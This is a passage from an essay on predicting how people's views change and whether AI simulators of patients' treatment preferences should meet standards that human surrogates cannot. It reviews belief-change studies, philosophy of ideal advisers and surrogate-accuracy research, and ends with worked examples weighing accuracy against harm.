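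People often expect other people's opinions to move towards their own. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers et al. (2017) asked 602 Americans what percentage of the survey's participants supported Donald Trump and what percentage would in a year. His supporters estimated 49% now and 57% in a year, while other participants estimated 37% and 29%. The groups predicted opposite changes, so they couldn't both be right.

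This doesn't show whether either group expected their own views to change. But someone who thinks others will agree with her once they know more probably doesn't expect that learning more would change her own mind. Indeed, Rogers et al. found that the tendency to expect others to come around was strongest for views people regarded as objective. In seven studies, *People Judge Others to Have More Voluntary Control Over Beliefs* (Cusimano and Goodwin, 2020) found that people thought others were better able to change their beliefs at will than they were themselves.

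### Noticing a change afterwards

People could learn how changeable their opinions are if they remembered earlier changes, but they often don't. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) studied students with a clear opinion on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Six to eleven weeks after giving their opinion, the students read a one-sided text of about 1,900 words, then gave their opinion again and tried to recall their original answer. In the table, 1 is the strongest form of the student's original opinion, 5 is unsure and 9 is the strongest form of the opposite opinion.

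| Text | Original answer | Answer after reading | Original answer as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed their opinion (128 students in experiment 1) | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Supported their opinion (experiment 1) | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Opposed their opinion (117 students in experiment 2) | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Supported their opinion (experiment 2) | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In both experiments, students who read an opposing text moved by nearly 1.8 points on average, but their recollections implied a change of only 0.44. The text caused only part of the actual change, because the researchers had selected students with strong opinions, and such people tend to give milder answers when asked again. Even students who read a supporting text moved towards the middle, by 0.42 points in the first experiment. Subtracting this leaves a change of about 1.4 points from the opposing text, still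 much more than the students recalled.

Students who understood or remembered the text better were no better at recalling their original answer. Many had probably forgotten the number they circled and inferred it from what they now believed, so they could have noticed the change while reading and forgotten it later. Wolfe and Williams also describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, in which high school students discussed bussing pupils to achieve racial integration. In each group, a person working with the researchers argued against the students' shared position. The students tended to move towards that person's view, and then recalled their earlier attitudes as closer to their new ones than they had been.

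People sometimes make the opposite mistake and report a change that did not happen. In research on whether balanced arguments make people more extreme, participants often say their attitude has hardened, but Wolfe and Williams note that ratings taken before and after reading tend not to show this. A simulator may therefore learn little about how readily Maria's views change from her answer to how often arguments have changed her mind.

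### Models that forecast changes of mind

AI models have not clearly done better at forecasting changes of mind. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) tested two Llama models on discussions from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view, even partly. The models read each discussion up to a random point and estimated the probability of a delta. The researchers also adjusted these estimates using a small amount of data.

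The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the poster awarded a delta and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Freeborn and colleagues report skill scores that compare each model with the base rate, and the base rate's Brier score follows from these.

| Forecast | Brier score | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.312 | 0.238 |
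| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.282 | 0.236 |
| Base rate for every discussion | 0.231 | |

Even after adjustment, both models did slightly worse than giving every discussion the same probability. The score for this base-rate prediction is consistent with about 64% of discussions ending in a delta. If that was the figure, always predicting a delta would have given an F1 score of 0.78, compared with about 0.77 for the models.

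These old models knew little about the posters, so a frontier model given a long interview with each poster might do much better. Nobody asked the posters for their own forecasts, so the results don't show whether people forecast better than models.

Freeborn and colleagues say that prediction improved markedly when they added the type of argument in each reply, but they give no Brier scores for these forecasts. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to earn a delta, and replies that attacked the poster's assumptions were less likely to. This may just be because people are more willing to concede points to a poster who is already changing their mind. But if the tone of a reply does affect the outcome, Maria's conclusion will depend partly on who argues with her and how politely they do it.

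A developer could simulate a discussion instead of forecasting its result. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes debates among six simulated citizens, three on each side. In some of the groups run on GPT-6-sol, 47% of the citizens had changed sides by the third round, while in others none had. The researchers also had simulated citizens answer the survey again without any debate. This control matters because a model that changes its answer when asked twice could seem to have been persuaded by an argument.

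### What a fully informed adviser would want

People may change their minds after a discussion because of a good argument, a charming opponent or tiredness. A reflective view is meant to exclude the effects of charm and tiredness. Some philosophers have used a similar idea to define what is good for a person as what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want for their actual self.

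Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want him to drink clear liquids, so for Railton clear liquids are good for him, even though he craves milk. What matters is what the informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink, rather than what he would want to drink himself, since he may not be thirsty.

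Michael Smith gives a similar account of what people have reason to do in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He illustrates the adviser's role with a squash player who is furious after losing. A perfectly calm version of the player would shake the winner's hand. But if the actual player might hit the winner when he got close, his calm self would advise him to leave. Smith also thinks that fully rational people with the same information would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. Railton, by contrast, thinks that what is good for two people can differ because they are different people.

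In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that the adviser could know enough. To compare the lives open to Maria, the adviser must know what each would be like, and descriptions may not convey this. The adviser could live each life in turn, but earlier lives would affect the experience of later ones. Sobel gives one example of an Amish life, part of which is not knowing what other lives are like. Someone who remembered several modern lives couldn't experience it that way.

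The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel questions whether anyone could judge well after suddenly remembering so many lives. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that what people can appreciate depends on their character. For example, someone may need a trusting nature to fully appreciate one life and a suspicious nature to fully appreciate another. Rosati also asks why Maria should accept advice from someone so unlike herself.

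Defenders can reply that the adviser doesn't need to know every possible life. To advise Maria on whether to share a vegetarian kitchen, it may be enough to know what a few likely versions of that household would be like. People who have lived in both a village and a city already make such comparisons, and their judgements can be useful even if imperfect. This reply is convincing for many everyday choices, but less so for choices between very different lives.

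Another reply is to use several advisers. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggest simulating versions of a person that develop along different paths, then letting them vote and bargain, so that no single version has to hold all the experiences. But the result may depend on which versions take part and how the voting works. If three versions of Maria reject factory farming and two accept it, a majority vote rejects it, but a rule that gives more weight to versions closer to the present Maria might accept it.

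### Experiences that change the person judging them

L. A. Paul presents a related problem for real decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, such as the taste of an unfamiliar fruit. Some also change what people care about. Paul thinks becoming a parent can do both.

A standard way to make a decision is to give each possible outcome a value, multiply that value by the outcome's probability and add up the results. Paul argues that Maria can't do this for parenthood if the value depends on what being a parent would be like for her, which she can't know until she is one. Parenthood may also change her values, so even if she could foresee the experience, she would have to decide whether to judge it by her current values or her later ones.

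One reply is to treat an unknown value like any other uncertainty. Suppose staying childless has a value of 0 for Maria, and evidence from similar parents suggests a 70% chance that she would value parenthood at +6 and a 30% chance that she would value it at −4. The expected value of parenthood is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3, so she can decide without knowing what parenthood is like. Paul responds that a person who decides such a personal matter from statistics about others is no longer choosing from her own point of view. That may be a real loss, but the estimate could still be accurate.

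Elizabeth Barnes replies in *What You Can Expect When You Don't Want to Be Expecting* (2015) that people can judge some outcomes without knowing what it is like to experience them. For example, a woman who values her present life and doesn't want parenthood to change her can reasonably decide against having children.

Neither reply fully resolves the problem of changing values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the values a person has at different times. Suppose Maria would rate parenthood at −2 by her present values and at +6 by her later ones. With equal weights the average is +2, but with 80% of the weight on her present values it is −0.4. Data from other parents could help a simulator predict both ratings, but could not alone determine the weights.

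This matters for reflective views because experience is one way of becoming better informed. Even if Maria reasoned carefully, her views about what matters might depend on whether she had raised children. The patients and healthy people in the dialysis example might likewise disagree even after careful reasoning.

### Two books in a different order

Even reading can have this effect. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 50% chance that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, which is odds of 1 to 1. One book argues that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and another argues that morality is an agreement among people who can keep it. Reading the book on animal suffering first would multiply her odds by 4, while reading the other first would divide them by 4.

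If each book had the same effect whenever she read it, she would end up back at 50% whichever she read first. But suppose the first book makes her read the second more critically, so that the second changes her odds by a factor of only 2.

| Order | Odds after the first book | Odds after both | Final probability that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal suffering, then agreement | 4 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 67% |
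| Agreement, then animal suffering | 1/4 | 1/4 × 2 = 1/2 | 33% |

Maria reads the same two books in both cases, but ends up on opposite sides of the question depending on which she reads first. If the books only contained evidence about a fixed fact, this would be a mistake, because combining the evidence correctly gives the same result in either order. But the first book may have changed what she counts as a good reason. Then it is less clear that she made a mistake, or in which of the two cases she made it.

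Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, found that even professional philosophers' judgements about versions of the trolley problem depended on which version they saw first. Making them wait and encouraging them to think about other versions did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among those who said they had a stable opinion on the issue, which suggests that people can't easily tell when the order of cases affects their judgement. These were quick judgements in a survey, though, and years of reflection might remove such effects.

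### Hard to predict or not yet fixed

Suppose that after reading the two books, Maria rereads both several times and gradually gives each its full weight. She ends up at 50% whichever she read first, so the effect of the order was temporary. Her reflective view is then fixed, at least for this way of reflecting, though it may be hard to predict. A forecast of 50% is correct, and one of 67% wrong, even if she never reads either book.

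If the two reading orders lead Maria to permanently different views, she has no single final view to predict until something determines the order. A simulator can still be accurate about each order separately, by predicting 67% for one and 33% for the other. If a coin toss will decide which book she reads first, an accurate simulator should give equal chances to her ending up on either side. It could then pick the right side only half the time, however much it knew about her. Nobody, including Maria, could do better without knowing the result of the toss.

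Researchers could estimate how often order matters by randomly assigning it. If 70% of people who read the animal book first ended up thinking that factory farming is wrong, compared with 45% of those who read it second, the order would determine the final view of at least about 25% of people. The share could be higher because some people might react in the opposite way and cancel out others. But the experiment wouldn't show whose views depended on the order, because nobody can read both books first.

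A developer can run a simulator of Maria in both orders. If the two runs give different results, her view may depend on the order, or the model may be inconsistent. Repeating each order many times would help to distinguish these, but the results would show something about Maria only if the model accurately represented how she responds to arguments.

The question "What would Maria think after reflection?" doesn't specify the order in which she reads or other details of how she reflects. If every reasonable way of reflecting leads her to the same view, these details don't matter. Otherwise, someone has to decide which ways of reflecting count before a forecast can be right or wrong. Maria may have preferences about how she reflects, such as hearing the strongest case on each side first, but those preferences could also change as she reflects.

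## Whether simulators should meet a standard people cannot

People often mispredict their own feelings, choices and values, so it can seem unfair to reject a simulator for making similar mistakes. But it can also seem reckless to let a simulator decide something for Maria just because it guesses no worse than she does. Doctors and ethicists have debated a similar problem for decades, because when patients become too ill to say which treatment they want, somebody else has to work it out.

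### How well relatives predict a patient's choice

When patients lose the capacity to decide, a surrogate, usually a close relative, often decides for them. In many countries the surrogate is supposed to use substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into the factual question of what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if she could, and the moral claim that the right choice is the one she would have made. The main alternative is to choose whatever best promotes the patient's well-being.

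Researchers measure surrogates' accuracy by asking patients whether they would want a treatment in an imagined illness, and separately asking the surrogates to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those who were simply next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%. It includes a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate, so such conversations may sometimes help.

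It is hard to tell whether 68% is good without knowing the base rate. Another study, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs about treatment for a stroke, and the surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall. The table shows three of the four choices, and its last column gives the accuracy of always guessing the option most patients preferred.

| Choice | Surrogates | Same guess for everybody |
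|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

In each case, a stranger who knew only what most patients wanted would have predicted better than the surrogates did.

All these studies score surrogates on how well they match patients' predictions of their own choices. A surrogate could therefore match every prediction and still choose a treatment that the patient would have rejected once she was ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises the same problem for AI models, since a sizeable minority of patients change their advance choices.

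### From population rules to personal simulators

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse it. Where a scenario gave no numbers, the researchers went by whether it described the prospects positively or negatively. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than most.

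Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a fuller "patient preference predictor", which would survey many people and infer a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age and gender. Critics objected that a decision based on statistics about similar people doesn't respect the individual, even if it is accurate. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed simulating each patient with a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, medical records or questionnaire answers. Families could ask the model what the patient would want, how sure she would be, and how involved she would want them to be.

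Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that this design fails whatever the patient has written. If her emails show what she would want, her family would do better to read them, because they could also see when she wrote them and whether she was joking. If the emails don't show this, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training, and the family can't tell that it has done so. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find the patient's relevant statements and present them word for word.

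The search tool would be easier to check, but someone would still have to work out what the statements imply. Suppose a patient never mentioned ventilators but twice turned down treatments that would have left her dependent on others. Her daughter might or might not interpret these refusals better than a model would. Researchers could test this by giving some surrogates the retrieved statements and comparing their predictions with a simulator's.

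Tests of such predictors began only recently. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Its statistical models were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' own partners. That accuracy is useful if opinion was evenly divided, but if 70% of participants wanted resuscitation, guessing "yes" for everyone would have been about as accurate.

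In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained a simulator based on GPT-4o and considered resuscitation in five scenarios. Agreement between the participants and the simulator was 86.7%, though the figure is imprecise with so few people. The scenarios also ranged from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live, so predicting what most people want in each might have been enough for a high score.

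Other researchers have used synthetic patients, whose choices come from a statistical model of real patients' answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a record of 28 choices by each of 50 such patients. It predicted their other choices correctly 70.5% of the time. With only five choices to learn from, it was right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With synthetic patients, researchers can easily vary how much information the model gets, but they can't learn whether a real person would choose differently once ill.

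Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, hope that long interviews about medical values could produce simulators with "something like 85% accuracy", which would be much better than most surrogates. They take the figure from an earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues, which divided the simulators' accuracy by the rate at which participants gave the same answers when retested. If people repeat about 80% of their answers, a score of 85% means a raw accuracy of about 68%, the same as the average for surrogates. This removes the simulators' apparent advantage, but it does not show that they are as good as surrogates, because survey questions and treatment choices are too different.

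### Holding simulators and people to the same standard

Earp and colleagues also give the clearest defense of what could be called the parity argument: a simulator shouldn't have to pass a test that no person could pass. Some of their critics wanted certainty that a decision would match the patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that medicine rarely offers certainty, and that nobody should impose criteria that "no human surrogate—or even the patient themselves—could meet". In their 2024 paper, they make a similar point about explanations. A son may correctly report that his mother would refuse a ventilator even if he doesn't know why she would, and few people would say that he had failed to respect her. Earp and colleagues warn against a double standard that would require a simulator to explain more than the son can.

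A hospital that rejects a simulator still has to treat the patient, and may have to rely on a worse guess. Some patients have no relative to ask. Earp and colleagues add that a simulator no more accurate than a surrogate might still be faster and ease the burden on families of deciding.

This reply is convincing against a demand for certainty, which would also rule out relatives and advance directives, though it is less convincing as a general rule. It would be unfair to blame Maria for failing to foresee how she will feel in ten years. But a hospital does not wrong a simulator by declining to use it, and hospitals routinely expect tools to do what no person can. For example, a nurse can't measure a temperature to a tenth of a degree by touch, but would send back a thermometer that couldn't either.

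Some of the critics whom Earp and colleagues answer reach a similar conclusion by considering the effort simulators require, though none of them argues from fairness. Ballantyne and Style object that a simulator only slightly more accurate than surrogates may not justify the effort of protecting the data, regulating the system and training staff. Earp and colleagues concede that the case for simulators would be strongest if they did substantially better than surrogates.

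The strength of the practical argument depends on what would replace the simulator. A hospital that rejects it could use a relative or a population rule, and Shalowitz and colleagues' simple rule did as well as relatives. Outside medicine, there may be no need to guess. Nobody has to predict today what Maria will think about factory farming at forty, because someone can ask her then if it matters.

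### A person's authority over her own decisions

Even if a simulator predicted Maria's later wishes exactly as accurately as she did, doctors couldn't necessarily consult it instead of her. When an adult can decide, doctors are supposed to follow her wishes, even if they think she will regret the decision. Marco Annoni has questioned whether a simulator protects patients' autonomy at all. The philosopher Jakob Mainz notes that people may also care how others predict their preferences. For example, someone might not want a hospital to infer her wishes from her social media posts.

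This argument can be taken further than these critics take it. When Maria refuses dialysis, she gives evidence about what she wants, but she also makes a decision, which she can take back tomorrow and whose consequences she will live with. A simulator's output of "refuse" is only a prediction, and greater accuracy would not make it Maria's decision. On this view, a simulator needs to meet a higher standard of accuracy than she does because accuracy is the only reason to rely on its output.

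One reply is that no option has all these features, because an unconscious patient can't take anything back and a relative's decision isn't the patient's own either. Relatives may have a different kind of authority, and many believe they do. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates. Although 21 of them supported the idea of a predictor, a common view was that surrogates should determine how the decision is made. The other five would not use one because they chose what they thought was best for the patient, not what she would have chosen.

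Patients may see this differently. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still prioritized involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

Maria could also give a simulator some of her authority. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that people could state in an advance directive whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to guide decisions. Another proposal is for a simulator to draft the directive while the patient can still correct it. Even if Maria approves the draft, she may not have correctly foreseen what she will want.

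Her authority also covers her wishes but not her forecasts. If she refuses dialysis, her doctors have a reason to respect that even if she is bad at forecasting. But if she predicts that she will never change her mind about meat, someone with better evidence can reasonably disagree. The argument from authority therefore gives little reason to hold a simulator's forecasts to a higher standard when nobody will act on them without asking her.

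A simulator could, however, intrude on a patient's authority if people treat its predictions as a better guide to her values than her own word. Earp and colleagues want it to predict the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, which is not always the one she would choose. Their example is a patient who would refuse an intravenous drug because of an extreme fear of needles. The example is reasonable, but the aim makes the simulator harder to test. If its prediction differs from what the patient says, its developers can always claim that it has found her deeper values. To prevent this, they would have to say beforehand what would count as a mistake, such as the patient still refusing the drug after treatment for her fear. They may be unable to specify this when her views after reflection are not yet fixed.

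### Shared errors and influence on the person

Even if a simulator made fewer mistakes than relatives, its mistakes could be distributed less fairly. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients would refuse a treatment, and the other 200, who are all the members of one religious community, would accept it. Relatives predict correctly for 68% of each group. A simulator that predicts refusal for everyone is right 80% of the time but wrong about every member of the community.

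*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that predictors trained on imbalanced data could repeat or worsen existing disparities, partly because medical records often contain little about what marginalised patients want. It predicts that models built from a patient's own data will do much better. But a simulator with little information about the patient may fall back on general patterns, as Marchegiani points out, and the problem would then return.

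A defender of simulators could reply that shared errors are easier to correct. A hospital that checked accuracy separately for each community would discover the mistake in this example at once and could fix it for all 200 patients. It can't do the same for hundreds of relatives who are each wrong for a different reason. This only helps if someone collects and checks the data for each community, so a single figure for overall accuracy is not enough.

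A simulator's answer may also change the person it describes. *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which advice written by a language model was non-inferior to clinicians' advice in influencing what patients with advanced cancer wanted. The trial tested advice, not predictions, so it is only indirect evidence. But if Maria hears that she "would refuse", she may come to see refusal as her settled view, and the prediction will then be right partly because she heard it.

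Researchers could measure how seeing a prediction influences people's answers by recording everyone's answer first, showing the prediction to a random half, and asking everyone again later. If those who saw the prediction moved towards it more often than the others did, the difference would be its influence.

Relatives and doctors influence patients too, and some influence is welcome. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a planned "co-pilot" that would point out tensions between a patient's priorities and help her apply them to a decision. If she changes her mind because the co-pilot reminded her of something she cares about, she may be grateful. Her later agreement would then suggest that it had helped or persuaded her, not that it had predicted her accurately.

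Families of unconscious patients may also find a simulator hard to ignore. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that people facing a painful choice will feel they should go along with an answer that looks direct and quantitative. The simulator's advice could then become binding in practice, even if hospital policy leaves the decision to the family.

### Beating the available alternatives

A third approach is to compare a simulator with whatever else is available for the same decision, so the standard it must meet depends on how it is used. Earp and colleagues favour this in their reply to critics, and some of the critics accept a version of it. Biller-Andorno and colleagues say that a simulator should demonstrably outperform surrogates if doctors will use it to question surrogates' judgements or settle disputes between them.

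Nobody in this debate gives a full list of what simulators should be compared with, but research on self-prediction suggests three comparisons. One is the person's own forecast, because people predicted their own film ratings better than recommender systems did. Another is the base rate, which was more accurate than surrogates' predictions about stroke treatment. For predictions about the future, a forecast of no change is also necessary, because it was more accurate than people's own forecasts of their life satisfaction.

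It would also be useful to compare a simulator with a simple statistical model fitted to the person's earlier choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models given examples of a person's choices about kidney allocation became little or no better at predicting that person's other choices. Simple models trained on the same 20 examples did much better, with one reaching 82% accuracy, so the examples contained information that the language models did not use.

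A simulator should also be well calibrated, since a family will treat a 60% chance differently from a 95% chance. In Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, GPT-4 predicted which donor kidneys 605 synthetic patients would choose. After seeing five earlier choices, it was right 80.0% of the time, and its average stated confidence was about 79. The close match is encouraging, but a model that gave a confidence of 79 for every patient would match equally well. A proper test would compare confidence with accuracy separately for more and less confident predictions.

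When a simulator has too little evidence, it should decline to answer. Marchegiani's objection is largely that existing proposals would produce a fluent answer anyway. But declining can make a simulator look better than it is. If it answers only the easiest fifth of the questions, it may be very accurate, but a population rule may be very accurate on those questions too. Evaluators should therefore score all the alternatives on the questions the simulator answered, and report how many it declined.

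This approach is weak when every alternative is poor, because a simulator can beat them all and still be too unreliable for the decision. Medicine already has stricter standards for some predictions that can lead to a death. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus*, which covers patients with prolonged seizures, required high certainty before recommending that doctors use a predictor of poor recovery when counseling families. A false prediction could lead a family to withdraw treatment from someone who would have recovered, which the guideline panel thought most people would consider far worse than a long period of uncertainty.

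### One simulator under each standard

Suppose a clinic follows 1,000 people who are about to start dialysis. Each predicts whether they will want to continue after six months, and 60% are right. They all expect their preferences to stay the same, so the no-change forecast is also right 60% of the time. After six months, 65% want to continue, so guessing "continue" for everyone is right 65% of the time. A simulator is right 70% of the time. When the clinic asks the patients again two weeks later, 80% give the same answer.

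The table shows what each standard would permit for this simulator. "Advice" means a patient or surrogate hears the prediction and can reject it. "Binding" means doctors act on the prediction for a later patient who can't speak.

| Standard | Requirement | Advice | Binding decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% accuracy | No | No |
| Retest agreement | At least 80% accuracy | No | No |
| Parity with the patient | At least 60% accuracy | Yes | Yes |
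| Authority | The patient keeps or delegates the decision | Yes | Only if she agreed in advance |
| Comparison with alternatives | Beats 60% and 65%, is calibrated and declines when unsure | Yes, if calibrated | Only if it does less harm than the alternatives |

Earp and colleagues want their simulator to inform surrogates, not replace them, so they would not support making its predictions binding, even though a standard of parity alone would permit it. Parity with the patient is also too weak a standard for advice, because a simulator that was right 62% of the time would meet it, although the clinic would be right more often if it guessed "continue" for everyone.

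Requiring 80% accuracy may be too demanding. The standard matches how often patients give the same answer two weeks apart, when they already know what dialysis is like. Their forecasts from before treatment are right only 60% of the time, and possibly no predictor could reach 80% from the information available then. Retest agreement is also not a strict ceiling on accuracy. If the clinic rejects the simulator for falling short of 80% and uses the base rate instead, it will make 350 mistakes per 1,000 patients instead of 300.

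If the difference is real, it is a good reason to use the simulator for advice. But in a trial with only 100 patients, a lead of five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

For a binding decision, the clinic also needs to know which mistakes the simulator makes. Of the 1,000 patients, 650 want to continue dialysis and 350 want to stop. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts "stop" for 120 of those who want to continue and "continue" for 180 of those who want to stop. Stopping dialysis usually leads to death, so the clinic counts wrongly stopping it as nine times as bad as wrongly continuing it.

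| Policy | Wrongful stops | Unwanted treatment | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue for everyone | 0 | 350 | 350 |
| Always follow the simulator | 120 | 180 | 120 × 9 + 180 = 1,260 |
| Stop only when the simulator is over 90% sure | 3 | 293 | 3 × 9 + 293 = 320 |

Always following the simulator does far more harm than ignoring it, even though the simulator is more accurate than the base rate. Under the last policy, the clinic stops treatment only for patients who the simulator is over 90% sure want to stop. The calculation assumes that there are 60 such patients and that 57 of them do want to stop. This policy reduces the harm slightly, and only because the simulator's high confidence is justified.

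The 90% threshold follows from the weight of nine. If a wrongful stop is w times as bad as an unwanted treatment, and p is the probability that the patient wants to stop, then stopping does less expected harm when

(1 − p) × w < p, which means p > w / (w + 1).

With a weight of 9, the threshold is 90%. The weight is a value judgement, and patients differ. For someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and following the simulator causes a total harm of 300, compared with 350 for continuing. The clinic could therefore ask each patient in advance how she would weigh the two mistakes and whether she wants doctors to use a simulator at all.
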